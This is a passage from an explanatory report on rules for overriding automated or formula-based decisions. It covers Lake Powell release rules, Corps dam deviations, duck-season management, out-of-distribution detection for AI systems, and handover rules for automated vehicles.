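A 2024 supplement to the guidelines formalized the improvised step of 2022, allowing Interior to reduce releases to protect a level of 3,500 feet in Powell. Two years later, Interior needed a much larger reduction. Snowpack in the winter of 2025–26 was the lowest since records began in the 1930s. By February, the bureau was forecasting that Powell could reach 3,490 feet in December, according to Arizona Public Radio's *Lake Powell could reach ‘minimum power pool’ by end of year* (2026). By April, the bureau's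 median forecast for the end of the year, without further action, was 3,471 feet.

Interior then cut the year's release by a fifth, from 7.48 million to 6.0 million acre-feet. The cut was three times that of 2022. Interior also ordered 660,000 to 1 million acre-feet released from Flaming Gorge. Officials expected the two measures to raise Powell by roughly 54 feet. They also expected Mead's hydropower output to fall by as much as 40%, as Straight Arrow News' *Emergency water release ordered as Colorado River crisis reaches a breaking point* reported.

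The Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) describes the measures since 2021 as a successful effort to keep Lake Powell above 3,490 feet. The lake did stay above that level, though a very snowy winter in 2022–23 helped. But the overrides didn't correct the mismatch between what the river supplied and what people took from it. In August 2026, Lakes Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Powell began to fill in 1963.

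### What the successor rules say

The 2007 guidelines expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states could not agree on a replacement. In August, Interior imposed a replacement framework that lasts until 2036 and allows yearly releases from Lake Powell of 5.0 to 12.0 million acre-feet. Within it, Interior will issue detailed guidelines, normally for two years at a time. If a future set falls outside the range of operations and impacts tested in the environmental study, Interior must carry out any further analysis the law requires before changing the rules.

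The Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) covers 2027 and 2028. It replaces a fixed release from Lake Powell with one chosen by simulation. If Powell's projected level on 1 October is at least 3,565 feet, the Bureau of Reclamation simulates releases of 8.23, 8.0 and 7.5 million acre-feet (maf), in that order, and adopts the first that keeps the lake at or above 3,510 feet all year. Between 3,540 and 3,565 feet, it tries 8.0, 7.5 and 7.0 maf. Below 3,540 feet, it tries only 7.0 maf, and if that would take the lake under 3,510 feet, it waits until April to choose a figure, normally between 6.0 and 7.0 maf. The August 2026 forecast put Powell in this lowest range for 2027, according to Maven's Notebook (2026).

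From October to April, the bureau repeats the forecast each month and can lower the release to 6.0 million acre-feet. The rule is therefore much more responsive than its predecessor, and it now permits a cut like the one in 2026.

The extraordinary circumstances provision applies if any monthly forecast shows Powell dropping below 3,500 feet by the following March. The Secretary of the Interior must then consult the states, the 30 tribes in the basin and others, and the release may fall to 5.0 maf, the lowest that Interior anticipates, only after that consultation. The framework does not specify what to do if 5.0 maf is still too much. The Secretary would then have only the reserved power to take emergency action, which the framework limits to what the emergency requires.

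The written grounds for using this power are very broad. They include dam safety, public health, other emergencies and, in the two-year guidelines, "unanticipated or unforeseen activities arising from actual operating experience". The framework uses "anticipated" where the guidelines use "unanticipated". This is probably a slip, but taken literally, it would extend the exception to events that Interior had expected.

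Temporary actions under the framework set no precedent and do not amend the guidelines, but past overrides still influence new ones. When the bureau decides in April how to split the burden between Powell's releases and the upstream reservoirs, the guidelines direct it to consider past reductions, with 2022 and 2026 as examples. Reduced releases from Powell provided 49% of the water in 2022, but would provide 60–69% under the 2026 plan, depending on how much Flaming Gorge contributes. The lower states therefore have reason to prefer the 2022 split, and the upper states the 2026 one. Any state that considers a split unfair can request consultation, but the Secretary decides.

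The new rules also cut deliveries to the lower states by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, two and a half times the largest cut under the 2007 rules. Von Kaenel (2026) reported in *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* that the cuts put the immediate burden on those states and could lead to a legal fight between states. A single decision-maker can end a deadlock, but the losing side may take the dispute to court.

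### Deviations at flood-control dams

The US Army Corps of Engineers writes flood-control rules for its own dams and many owned by others. A dam's water control manual usually contains a curve showing how much space the operator must keep empty on each day of the year. If the lake rises above the curve, the operator has to release the extra water as soon as the river downstream can safely carry it. The Corps calls an override of the manual a deviation.

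In an emergency, such as a drowning, a chemical spill or a broken gate, the operator acts first and informs higher offices as soon as possible. The main restriction is that the action must not create conditions as bad as those it is meant to relieve. There is no fallback formula because different emergencies need different flows. Stopping the flow may help rescuers find a swimmer, while a spill may call for more water to dilute it. Normal operation resumes when the emergency is over.

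Planned deviations take longer. The Corps's local district assesses the flood risk, the alternatives, the expected benefits and the effects on the dam's other purposes, and the regional division decides whether to approve the request. The approval sets out what the operator may do and for how long. A permanent change requires revising the manual and conducting a separate environmental review.

The manual for Lake Mendocino in California required operators to release water stored above the winter limit even when no storm was coming. For the winter of 2019–20, the Corps approved a planned deviation that let them keep some of this water when forecasts were dry, and they saved about 11,000 acre-feet in a very dry year. One dry winter provides little evidence about the flood risk, which depends on how often forecasts miss a large storm, so the planners had to estimate that risk from simulations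 of past storms.

### Duck seasons without a duck survey

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used Adaptive Harvest Management to set duck-hunting seasons since 1995. Each spring, crews in aircraft survey ducks and ponds across much of Canada and the northern United States. For mallards in the middle of the continent, the Service feeds the results into four population models. Each model pairs one of two assumptions about hunting deaths (that they add to natural deaths or partly replace them) with one of two assumptions about how strongly crowding reduces breeding.

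Each model has a weight, which depends on how well it has predicted past surveys. After a new survey, the weights change by Bayes' rule:

new weight of model i = (old weight × pᵢ) / (sum of the same product over all four models)

Here pᵢ is the probability that model i assigned to the observed number of mallards. If all four models start with a weight of 25%, and one assigned the observed number twice the probability that each of the others did, its weight rises to 40% and the others fall to 20% each.

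An optimisation then uses the weighted models to find the best season for each combination of mallard and pond numbers. The choices are closed, restrictive, moderate and liberal, which differ in season length and the number of ducks a hunter may take each day. The optimisation maximises the long-run harvest, with a penalty if the population is likely to fall below its target.

The pandemic stopped the survey in 2020 and 2021. The Service chooses each season based on the previous spring's numbers, so this affected the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The Service used predictions from its models instead and chose liberal seasons both times. Several fisheries agreements list a missing survey as a trigger, but here the Service could substitute the predictions and run the rest of the method as usual.

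The substitute had two weaknesses. Without a survey, the Service could not test the models, so it could not learn from those years which model was better. The second year's prediction also started from the first year's prediction instead of from a count. If each year's prediction error is independent and of the same typical size, the typical error after two years without a survey is about 40% larger than after one year.

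When the crews flew again in 2022, they estimated 7.2 million mallards, 23% fewer than in 2019. The Service still chose a liberal season based on that count, so surveys in the missing years would probably not have changed its decisions. The fallback therefore did little harm, but it would have faced a harder test if the population had been close to the boundary between two kinds of season.

The Service's director also has an emergency power to close or suspend a season that has already begun if continuing it would pose an imminent threat to a bird population. If the government fails to act before a season, the birds remain protected, because US law prohibits hunting migratory birds unless the government opens a season. In a fishery, by contrast, deadlock can leave the old catch limit in force.

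### How these rules differ from those in fisheries

| Case | Trigger | Who decides | Fallback | Return to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Powell, 2027–28 | Forecast below 3,500 feet, or other extraordinary circumstances | Secretary of the Interior, after consultation where a forecast is the trigger | Release down to 5.0 maf, or other emergency action | When the action is no longer necessary; no fixed test |
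| Corps dam, emergency | An accident, spill, equipment failure or similar event | Dam operator, who reports afterwards | Whatever reduces the danger | End of the emergency |
| Corps dam, planned | A request with supporting analysis | Regional division | Operation as approved | End of the approved period |
| Duck seasons, 2020 and 2021 | No survey | Fish and Wildlife Service | Model predictions in place of counts | Next survey |

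The time available explains many of these differences. A dam operator may have only hours to respond to a spill, so waiting for a committee would defeat the purpose of the override. Interior took 25 days in 2022, which was fast for a decision involving seven states and was possible because a reservoir's level is easy to measure. By contrast, scientists may not learn of a failed southern bluefin spawning for four years.

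The number of decision-makers also matters. An international commission has to persuade governments to accept a formula that may cut their catch, and a narrow, listed exception reassures each government that the others can't escape the formula at will. Interior already has legal authority over the dams, so it doesn't need the states' votes, though it consults them, partly to avoid lawsuits.

General powers let an agency respond to events its rules don't list, which is why Interior could act in 2022 without first rewriting its rule. They also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an override is necessary or merely convenient. ICCAT's governments must wait for their scientists to find exceptional circumstances, but no independent body has to certify that a situation on the Colorado is extraordinary. The 3,500-foot threshold now provides a partial check, since anyone can see in the monthly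 forecast whether Interior has to open consultations.

Caution is also easier to define in a fishery than on the Colorado River. If scientists fear for a stock, the safer override is nearly always a smaller catch, so Basson and Polacheck could propose a minimum cut in advance. Holding water in Lake Powell protects Glen Canyon Dam but leaves less for Lake Mead and the people who depend on it. A fixed emergency cut in Powell's release would therefore decide in advance which half of the basin bears the loss, and the states have been unable to agree on that.

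## How can an AI system recognise inputs unlike those it was tested on?

Checking whether Lake Powell is below 3,500 feet is easy, and a fisheries committee has only a few indices to check. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels square, consists of 150,528 numbers, and no simulation defines which combinations of them an image classifier can handle. The classifier's designers have only a collection of examples, so a detector has to infer the limits of the tested range from those. Every new photograph differs from each example in most of its pixels, and the difficulty is working out which differences matter.

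### Foreign, shifted or wrong

The operator of an AI system may want to know whether an input is foreign (out-of-distribution), whether the stream of inputs has shifted, or whether the system's answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The system may correctly read an image from a new type of machine, even though that image is foreign, and miss a faint case of pneumonia in an image from a familiar machine, which isn't foreign. If the share of patients with pneumonia triples in a bad flu season, the stream has shifted, even though each image is ordinary on its own.

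Designers have often detected unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for detecting errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that a monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions. In their experiments, very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those scores did not identify the ones that caught the most errors.

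### Declared limits and simple checks

The easiest check compares the situation with limits that the designers set in advance. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, for example, and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. If other sensors measure a roll of 12 degrees, the monitor rejects the picture, whatever it looks like. Engineers can verify and certify such a rule because it is explicit.

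A system's declared limits don't always match its training data. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images against the limits they had declared, found that only 64% complied, and removed the rest before training.

A limit is also useless if nothing measures the condition it applies to. The declared conditions for the runway software included clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset didn't record the weather, so the monitor could check only position and attitude. Dario and colleagues added a second monitor, which measures each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It flags an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. Each extra check adds false alarms, as with fish surveys.

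A system can use sensor checks to reject a frame that is entirely black, or one identical to the frame before it while the aircraft is moving. These checks don't identify what the picture shows, so a motorway photographed in good light might well pass as a runway.

### Scores from inside the network

To judge content, most detectors use the AI system's own network. A classifier computes a number z for each class it knows, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

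p(class k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

A classifier assigns a probability to each class it knows, and the largest of these is its confidence. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed treating inputs with low confidence as suspect, and researchers still use this as a baseline. Its weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 1 across the known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs has to divide the probability between them when it is shown an aeroplane, and it may assign 99% to one.

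The energy score, which dates from 2020, keeps information that this conversion discards:

E = −log Σ e^(z_j)

Suppose one picture gives logits of 10 for cat and 5 for dog, and another gives 3 and −2. The confidence is 99.3% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. But the energy is −10.0 for the first picture and −3.0 for the second. The higher energy suggests that the second picture contains less of the features the network uses to identify either animal.

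Other detectors use the network's features, the few hundred or few thousand numbers that it computes just before the logits. The designers record these features for the training images and find the centre of each class. For a new image, the detector calculates the distance to the nearest centre, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which fisheries scientists use to check several variables together. Another version uses the distance to the nearest training images instead. Both versions can catch an input that the classifier labels with high confidence, if the input's features are unusual.

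*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a newer method, in which a monitor identifies the internal features that a landing system's position estimate depends on. If an image doesn't activate those features, the monitor discards the estimate, even if the image looks valid and the output has high confidence.

Disagreement among models is another possible sign of an unfamiliar input. To measure it, designers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then subtract the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of the average prediction. If one network gives a picture a 99% chance of being a cat and another gives it a 99% chance of being a dog, the result is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. If both give 50% for each, as they might for an ambiguous picture, the result is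 zero because their predictions are identical. This method requires running several networks on every input, and it fails when they all make the same mistake.

### From a score to a false-alarm rate

An energy of −3.0 means little by itself. The designers need to know how often ordinary inputs score as high, and they can find out by keeping some known cases out of training. With n of these calibration cases, the conformal p-value of a new input is

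p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration cases score at least as extremely as the new input, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, where the added 1s count the new input itself. If that input is of the same kind as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 0.5% chance of being among the five most extreme. The calculation works with any score, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes it as a "wrapper" for existing detectors.

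With n calibration cases, the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), so an operator with only 99 cases can't set a false-alarm rate below 1%. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, as *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out. With 999 cases and a threshold of 1%, the actual false-alarm rate for any one set will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%.

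Foreign cases left in the calibration set by mistake usually make the detector less sensitive, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). Suppose 10 of the 999 calibration cases are foreign and have very extreme scores. Any new input with a less extreme score than those 10 then has a p-value of at least 11/1,000, so it can't trigger an alarm at the 1% level.

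As with the bluefin trigger, the chance that an input is foreign depends on how common foreign inputs are, as well as on the p-value. A p-value of 0.005 therefore doesn't mean that the input has a 99.5% chance of being foreign.

### Detecting a shift in the stream

Some changes are too small to detect in any one input. Suppose a property of the images has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the tests, and its mean drifts to 0.1 in use. A check on single images with a 5% false-alarm rate would then flag 5.1% of them, an increase too small for anyone to notice. But if the operator compares the average of 10,000 old images with that of 10,000 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, and the shift is about seven times as large.

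This comparison is a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. One common version measures the difference between the sets, then pools the data and randomly splits them into two new groups many times. If very few splits produce a difference as large as the original, the incoming data have probably shifted. For images, the operator can compare features extracted by a neural network instead of a single property, or train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new. If this classifier does better than chance on inputs it was not trained on, the new inputs differ from the old ones.

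With enough data, a two-sample test will detect changes that don't matter, such as slightly brighter pictures in summer, but it can easily miss a few very strange inputs. If 10 images in 10,000 lay five standard deviations above the mean, they would move the average by only 0.005 standard deviations, well within its random error. An operator who wants to detect both overall shifts and rare strange inputs needs a two-sample test and a check on single inputs.

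### How many alarms reach a person

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are unlike those it was tested on. Its detector catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Inputs | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 10 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 108 |

People would review about 108 cases a day to find 8 foreign ones, and the detector would miss two more. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 3.6 hours, and more than nine alarms in ten would be false. A better detection rate would hardly change the workload, because people would still review about 110 cases if the detector caught all 10 foreign ones. The false-alarm rate matters far more. With a calibration set of 999 cases, uncertainty about that rate alone could mean anywhere from about 50 to 170 false alarms a day.

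### What current benchmarks show

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and then report the share of foreign inputs that it also accepts. In the example above, this setting would send about 500 ordinary inputs to people every day. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of 3.1 million images, argues for stricter control of false alarms and also reports results with 99% of ordinary inputs accepted.

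Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on a strong classifier for ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the missed alarms of the best detector for each set of foreign images:

| Foreign images | Number of images | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from the iNaturalist collection | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 17,632 | 5.8% |
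| NINCO, checked by hand for known classes | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% |
| SSB hard, classes similar to known ones | 49,000 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

The last set consists of images that differ only slightly from the training classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues found them in ImageNet-1k's own validation set, where earlier annotators had mislabelled them. A Denison barb, a freshwater fish, was labelled "electric ray". From 2,597 doubtful images, they kept the 655 they could confidently assign to something outside the 1,000 classes. Because all these images had already misled human annotators, the 65% figure is not an estimate of what an ordinary user should expect. But such inputs do occur, since these were in a dataset that researchers had used for years.

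The other figures are probably too favourable, because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results. An operator has to choose one before knowing which inputs will arrive. That choice is difficult, as *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) illustrates with a confidence score for models that match images to text. With one such model, the score missed 8.9% of the NINCO images when the known data were pet photographs, but 99.8% when the known data were satellite pictures, although the NINCO images look nothing like satellite pictures.

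Average results can also hide failures on the inputs that matter most. *ICONIC-444* reports that a detector called GRAM, set up to recognise almonds, accepted 93.4% of images of rye flakes. It also confused one class of glass shards with almond shell and accepted 31.6% of those images, an error that would concern a food company much more.

Detectors do worse on "near" foreign inputs than on "far" ones partly because of how the two groups are defined. For ImageNet, researchers assign datasets to these groups by how hard they are to detect rather than strictly by meaning, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

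Mistakes in building a test can produce much larger errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for unusual documents that had an AUROC of 0.326. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random foreign input as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test counted memos as foreign, but the model had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911.

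### What no detector can guarantee

Better engineering can't remove every failure, because a detector learns only from known inputs but must reject foreign ones it has never seen. Suppose that known inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a fifth of the inputs in use are foreign. If the foreign inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best rule accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no mistakes. If they all lie between 0.5 and 0.6, the best rule rejects that band, because it contains more foreign inputs (20% of all inputs) than known ones (8%). The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can learn the best rule for both.

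In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues proved general results about when detection is learnable. They call it learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as training examples accumulate, whatever the foreign inputs turn out to be within a stated set of possibilities. Detection isn't learnable if known and foreign inputs may overlap without restriction. Even if overlap is ruled out, detection based on standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

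Digital images technically meet that condition, since each of the 150,528 numbers has only 256 possible values. This helps little in practice, because there are far more possible images than any training set could cover. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection can succeed, such as when the new images clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

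Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful result under a weaker requirement, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the data, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection is then learnable if a gap of known width separates foreign inputs from familiar ones. Their method accepts a new input only if it lies within that width of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region.

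Covering a range of inputs with 20 dimensions, with each dimension divided into tenths and one example for every combination, would take 10^20 examples. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space they could fill, which may be why detectors work as well as they do, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks may have favourable properties of this sort. But an operator can't confirm that unfamiliar inputs that haven't arrived yet will be separated from the tested ones, and sometimes they clearly aren't. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives the example of a system trained on certain facial expressions that then sees the same face with a different expression.

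### Do common detectors measure the wrong thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more practical objection that neither confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input came from a different source. Confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and feature distance measures whether the input's features are unusual.

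A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. Detectors also make the opposite mistake and flag ordinary images as foreign. This happens with many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several known classes, because the classifier's choice of label is uncertain.

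Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies. Using many networks helps less as training data grow, because their outputs become more alike even on inputs unlike the training data. Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its examples resemble the foreign inputs that the system later receives. In one test, a network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines was given cups and skyscrapers as examples of this extra class. It then identified bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outside images improved detection on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy on noisy or altered versions of known images by more than 10 percentage points.

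Li and colleagues estimated how much detection error is unavoidable by training a simple classifier on the features of both known and foreign images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tried, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a hard set. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their classifier could only draw straight boundaries and a more flexible one might do better. Most of the gap between ordinary detectors and perfect detection lay between those detectors and this classifier, and came mostly from not knowing in advance which features would matter.

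Balachandran's results after correcting the memo mistake support this. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled foreign examples scored 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found a partial solution. They used models that match images to text, and gave them names of things outside the known classes as well as the names of the known classes. The detector flags an image if it matches the outside names better. A large language model supplied the names of about 20 close relatives of each class, some 19,600 in all. Adding these names reduced the average share of missed images in the hard set from 78% to 59%, and to 51% for the best model. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the foreign objects, the same model missed only 6%. The features therefore contained the information needed to detect these objects, but the detector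 needed the right names to use it. This fits Li and colleagues' diagnosis, but also suggests that a good guess about likely foreign inputs can help.

Guérin and colleagues' earlier proposal avoids part of the objection. If the aim is to catch wrong answers, uncertainty about the label is relevant, and it doesn't matter if a detector misses an unfamiliar input that the system handles correctly. But if the network confidently labels a dog as a cat, its confidence won't reveal the error.

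### Large language models

Developers rarely disclose what text they used to train a large language model, so a company that deploys one usually can't tell whether a prompt is unlike that text. The text is also so broad that few prompts are obviously unlike it. The company can still define its own tested range. If it tests a model on 2,000 customer questions, it can use some of them as calibration cases and look for later questions that differ from them. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news that receives a recipe. The model's training text may have included thousands of recipes, but nobody has shown that the model summarises them well.

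Many detectors for images assume a fixed list of classes, which a language model doesn't have. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *AP-OOD* uses information from the individual tokens to judge whether a whole text is unfamiliar, and reports better detection in summarisation and translation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments with Meta's LLaMA models in which further training on the known data could improve detection. Such methods are of limited use to a company that reaches a model only through its developer's servers and can't see or change its internals. The company can instead check the prompts with a separate, smaller model, but that model may be sensitive to different things.

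Detectors can also miss almost all text from an unfamiliar source. Li and colleagues trained BART, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data, but detectors based on its uncertainty missed more than 90% of the examples from two other collections. One of these, SNLI, uses the same task and the same three answers, so the model may have judged many of its examples correctly. The misses on SNLI therefore show that the detectors failed to recognise text from a new source, but not that they missed the model's errors.

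*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) looks directly for errors in a language model's output. It treats each choice of the next token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. Scores designed for detecting unfamiliar images can then be adapted to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. The method needs only one answer from the model and no extra training, and the paper reports strong accuracy on reasoning tasks. However, the ambiguity that Li and colleagues found in photographs may be a greater problem in text. A model can spread probability over several next words because each would continue the sentence well, and it can assign high probability to a common misconception.

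## When must an automated system hand a decision to a person?

Most rules that make an automated system hand a decision to a person use conditions that are relatively easy to check, such as the type of road, the distance to an obstacle, the expected harm from a mistake, or whether a user has authorised an action. Few depend on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is harder. The person's role also varies. A driver may have seconds to respond, an aircraft may switch to a second computer with nobody involved, and EU law gives people the power to override a system without requiring the system to prompt them.

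### Ten seconds to take over a car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the most detailed handover rule for cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without the driver's help. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h if a car going faster than 60 km/h can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

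The regulation sets much of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive. The driver can activate it only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, and only if the weather and the road allow it. The driver must be belted in and available to take over, and the system must have passed its own checks. Manufacturers add further limits by declaring a top speed, based on how far ahead the sensors can detect objects, and listing the types of situation in which the car will prompt the driver to take over.

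If one of these conditions lapses, the car must normally issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over. The regulation also gives specific triggers:

| Situation | When the car must ask |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detection |
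| Failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| Driver out of the seat | After more than one second |
| Seat belt unbuckled | On detection |
| Driver apparently unavailable | After a warning of at most 15 seconds |
| Driver brakes, accelerates or signals | As soon as the input is too strong to be accidental |

Four of these seven triggers concern the driver rather than the road or the system. A fisheries commission can assume its members will be available when a trigger is met, but a car has to keep checking that the driver is awake.

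The car keeps driving after it issues the demand. It shows a visual signal, adds a sound or a vibration, and switches off any film or game on the built-in screens. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which stops it with its hazard lights on. This manoeuvre must not start until ten seconds after the demand, unless there is a severe failure. The same clause sets no upper limit on the wait.

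At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the strongest deceleration the manoeuvre should normally use, takes another 163 metres. The car therefore has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before a planned event. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

A sudden hazard can leave too little time for a handover. A car at 130 km/h reaches a fallen load 200 metres ahead in five and a half seconds, before the end of the ten seconds the driver has to take over. The regulation therefore requires the system to handle the hazard itself, braking as hard as it can if necessary, and leaves the driver to take over for the rest of the journey. The system may not switch itself off because the situation is difficult.

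The car may also be slow to detect that nobody is available. It can classify a driver as available based on signs such as blinking or head movements from the last 30 seconds. If the driver falls asleep, up to 30 seconds can pass before the warning starts, then 15 before the demand to take over, and at least ten more before the car begins to stop. That adds up to 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at top speed. The system still drives normally during this time, so the delay matters mainly if something else also goes wrong.

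The driver can take control at any time, but a steering input must exceed a certain force and duration to have an effect. The car may also suppress an input if it calculates that the input would cause an imminent collision.

After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system switches off, the car may not move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the international standard ISO 23793-1:2024 also requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes after such a stop.

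### Cars with nobody to ask

Regulation 157 assumes that someone is in the driver's seat, but a robotaxi may have only passengers or be empty. In June 2026 a UN forum approved regulations that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global ones for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists the two parallel texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

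The two texts contain the same technical requirements but bind countries differently. Under the agreement behind Regulation 185, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected that regulation to take effect in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada are outside that agreement but voted for the second text. According to a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, titled *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country must then start its own process for adopting all or part of that text, and must explain in writing if it can't. Neither text therefore governed what a car had to do on the road in October 2026.

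The new rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, from features that require the car to act as its own fallback. An early version of the guidance implied that the two groups could meet different standards for a safe stop. SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, proposed a correction in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under its wording, both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules once the car has left its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to operate in.

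Regulation 157 sets many numerical requirements, but its successor relies more on argument. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. There is no single performance figure to meet. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adoption but objected that nobody can yet measure the draft's general standard, the performance of "a competent and careful human driver". Fisheries commissions have had the same argument over words such as "substantially", but there the scientists often wanted the looser wording.

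The Alliance also argued that manufacturers need little pressure to define the operational design domain precisely, because a loosely defined domain means more testing. This is a good argument about the first approval, but after that, each added road or type of weather makes the vehicle more useful to its owner, which gives the manufacturer a reason to expand the domain. The Alliance complained that the draft was unclear about how manufacturers could change the domain after certification.

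China's own binding standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a fallback user fails to take over, the vehicle must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so.

Any of these manoeuvres could fail. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a measure called transferability, the probability that a vehicle switches from its main driving system to its fallback safely and in time. Testers would record how long the vehicle takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe state, and where it stops. The result would apply only to the stated road conditions, type of fault, traffic situation and manoeuvre. Even if a fallback works in all of 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, and trials on dry roads provide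 little evidence about how it would perform on ice.

### When the fallback is a second machine

Aircraft and robots sometimes have to react faster than a person can take over. Engineers then use runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from a complex controller to a simple backup when the machine is about to cross a safety limit. The complex controller might be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The backup might only brake, hover or climb, which makes it simple enough for engineers to prove that it works from any state in which the monitor would switch to it. The standards organisation ASTM has published a standard practice, F3269, for building aircraft systems this way.

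Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second, and the backup brakes at 1 m/s². The stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

The robot travels 0.2 metres in the tenth of a second between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup when an obstacle ahead is 2.2 metres away. If the monitor waited until 2 metres, a robot that was 2.1 metres away at one check would be 1.9 metres away at the next, which is too close. A brake delay or a slippery floor would increase the distance needed.

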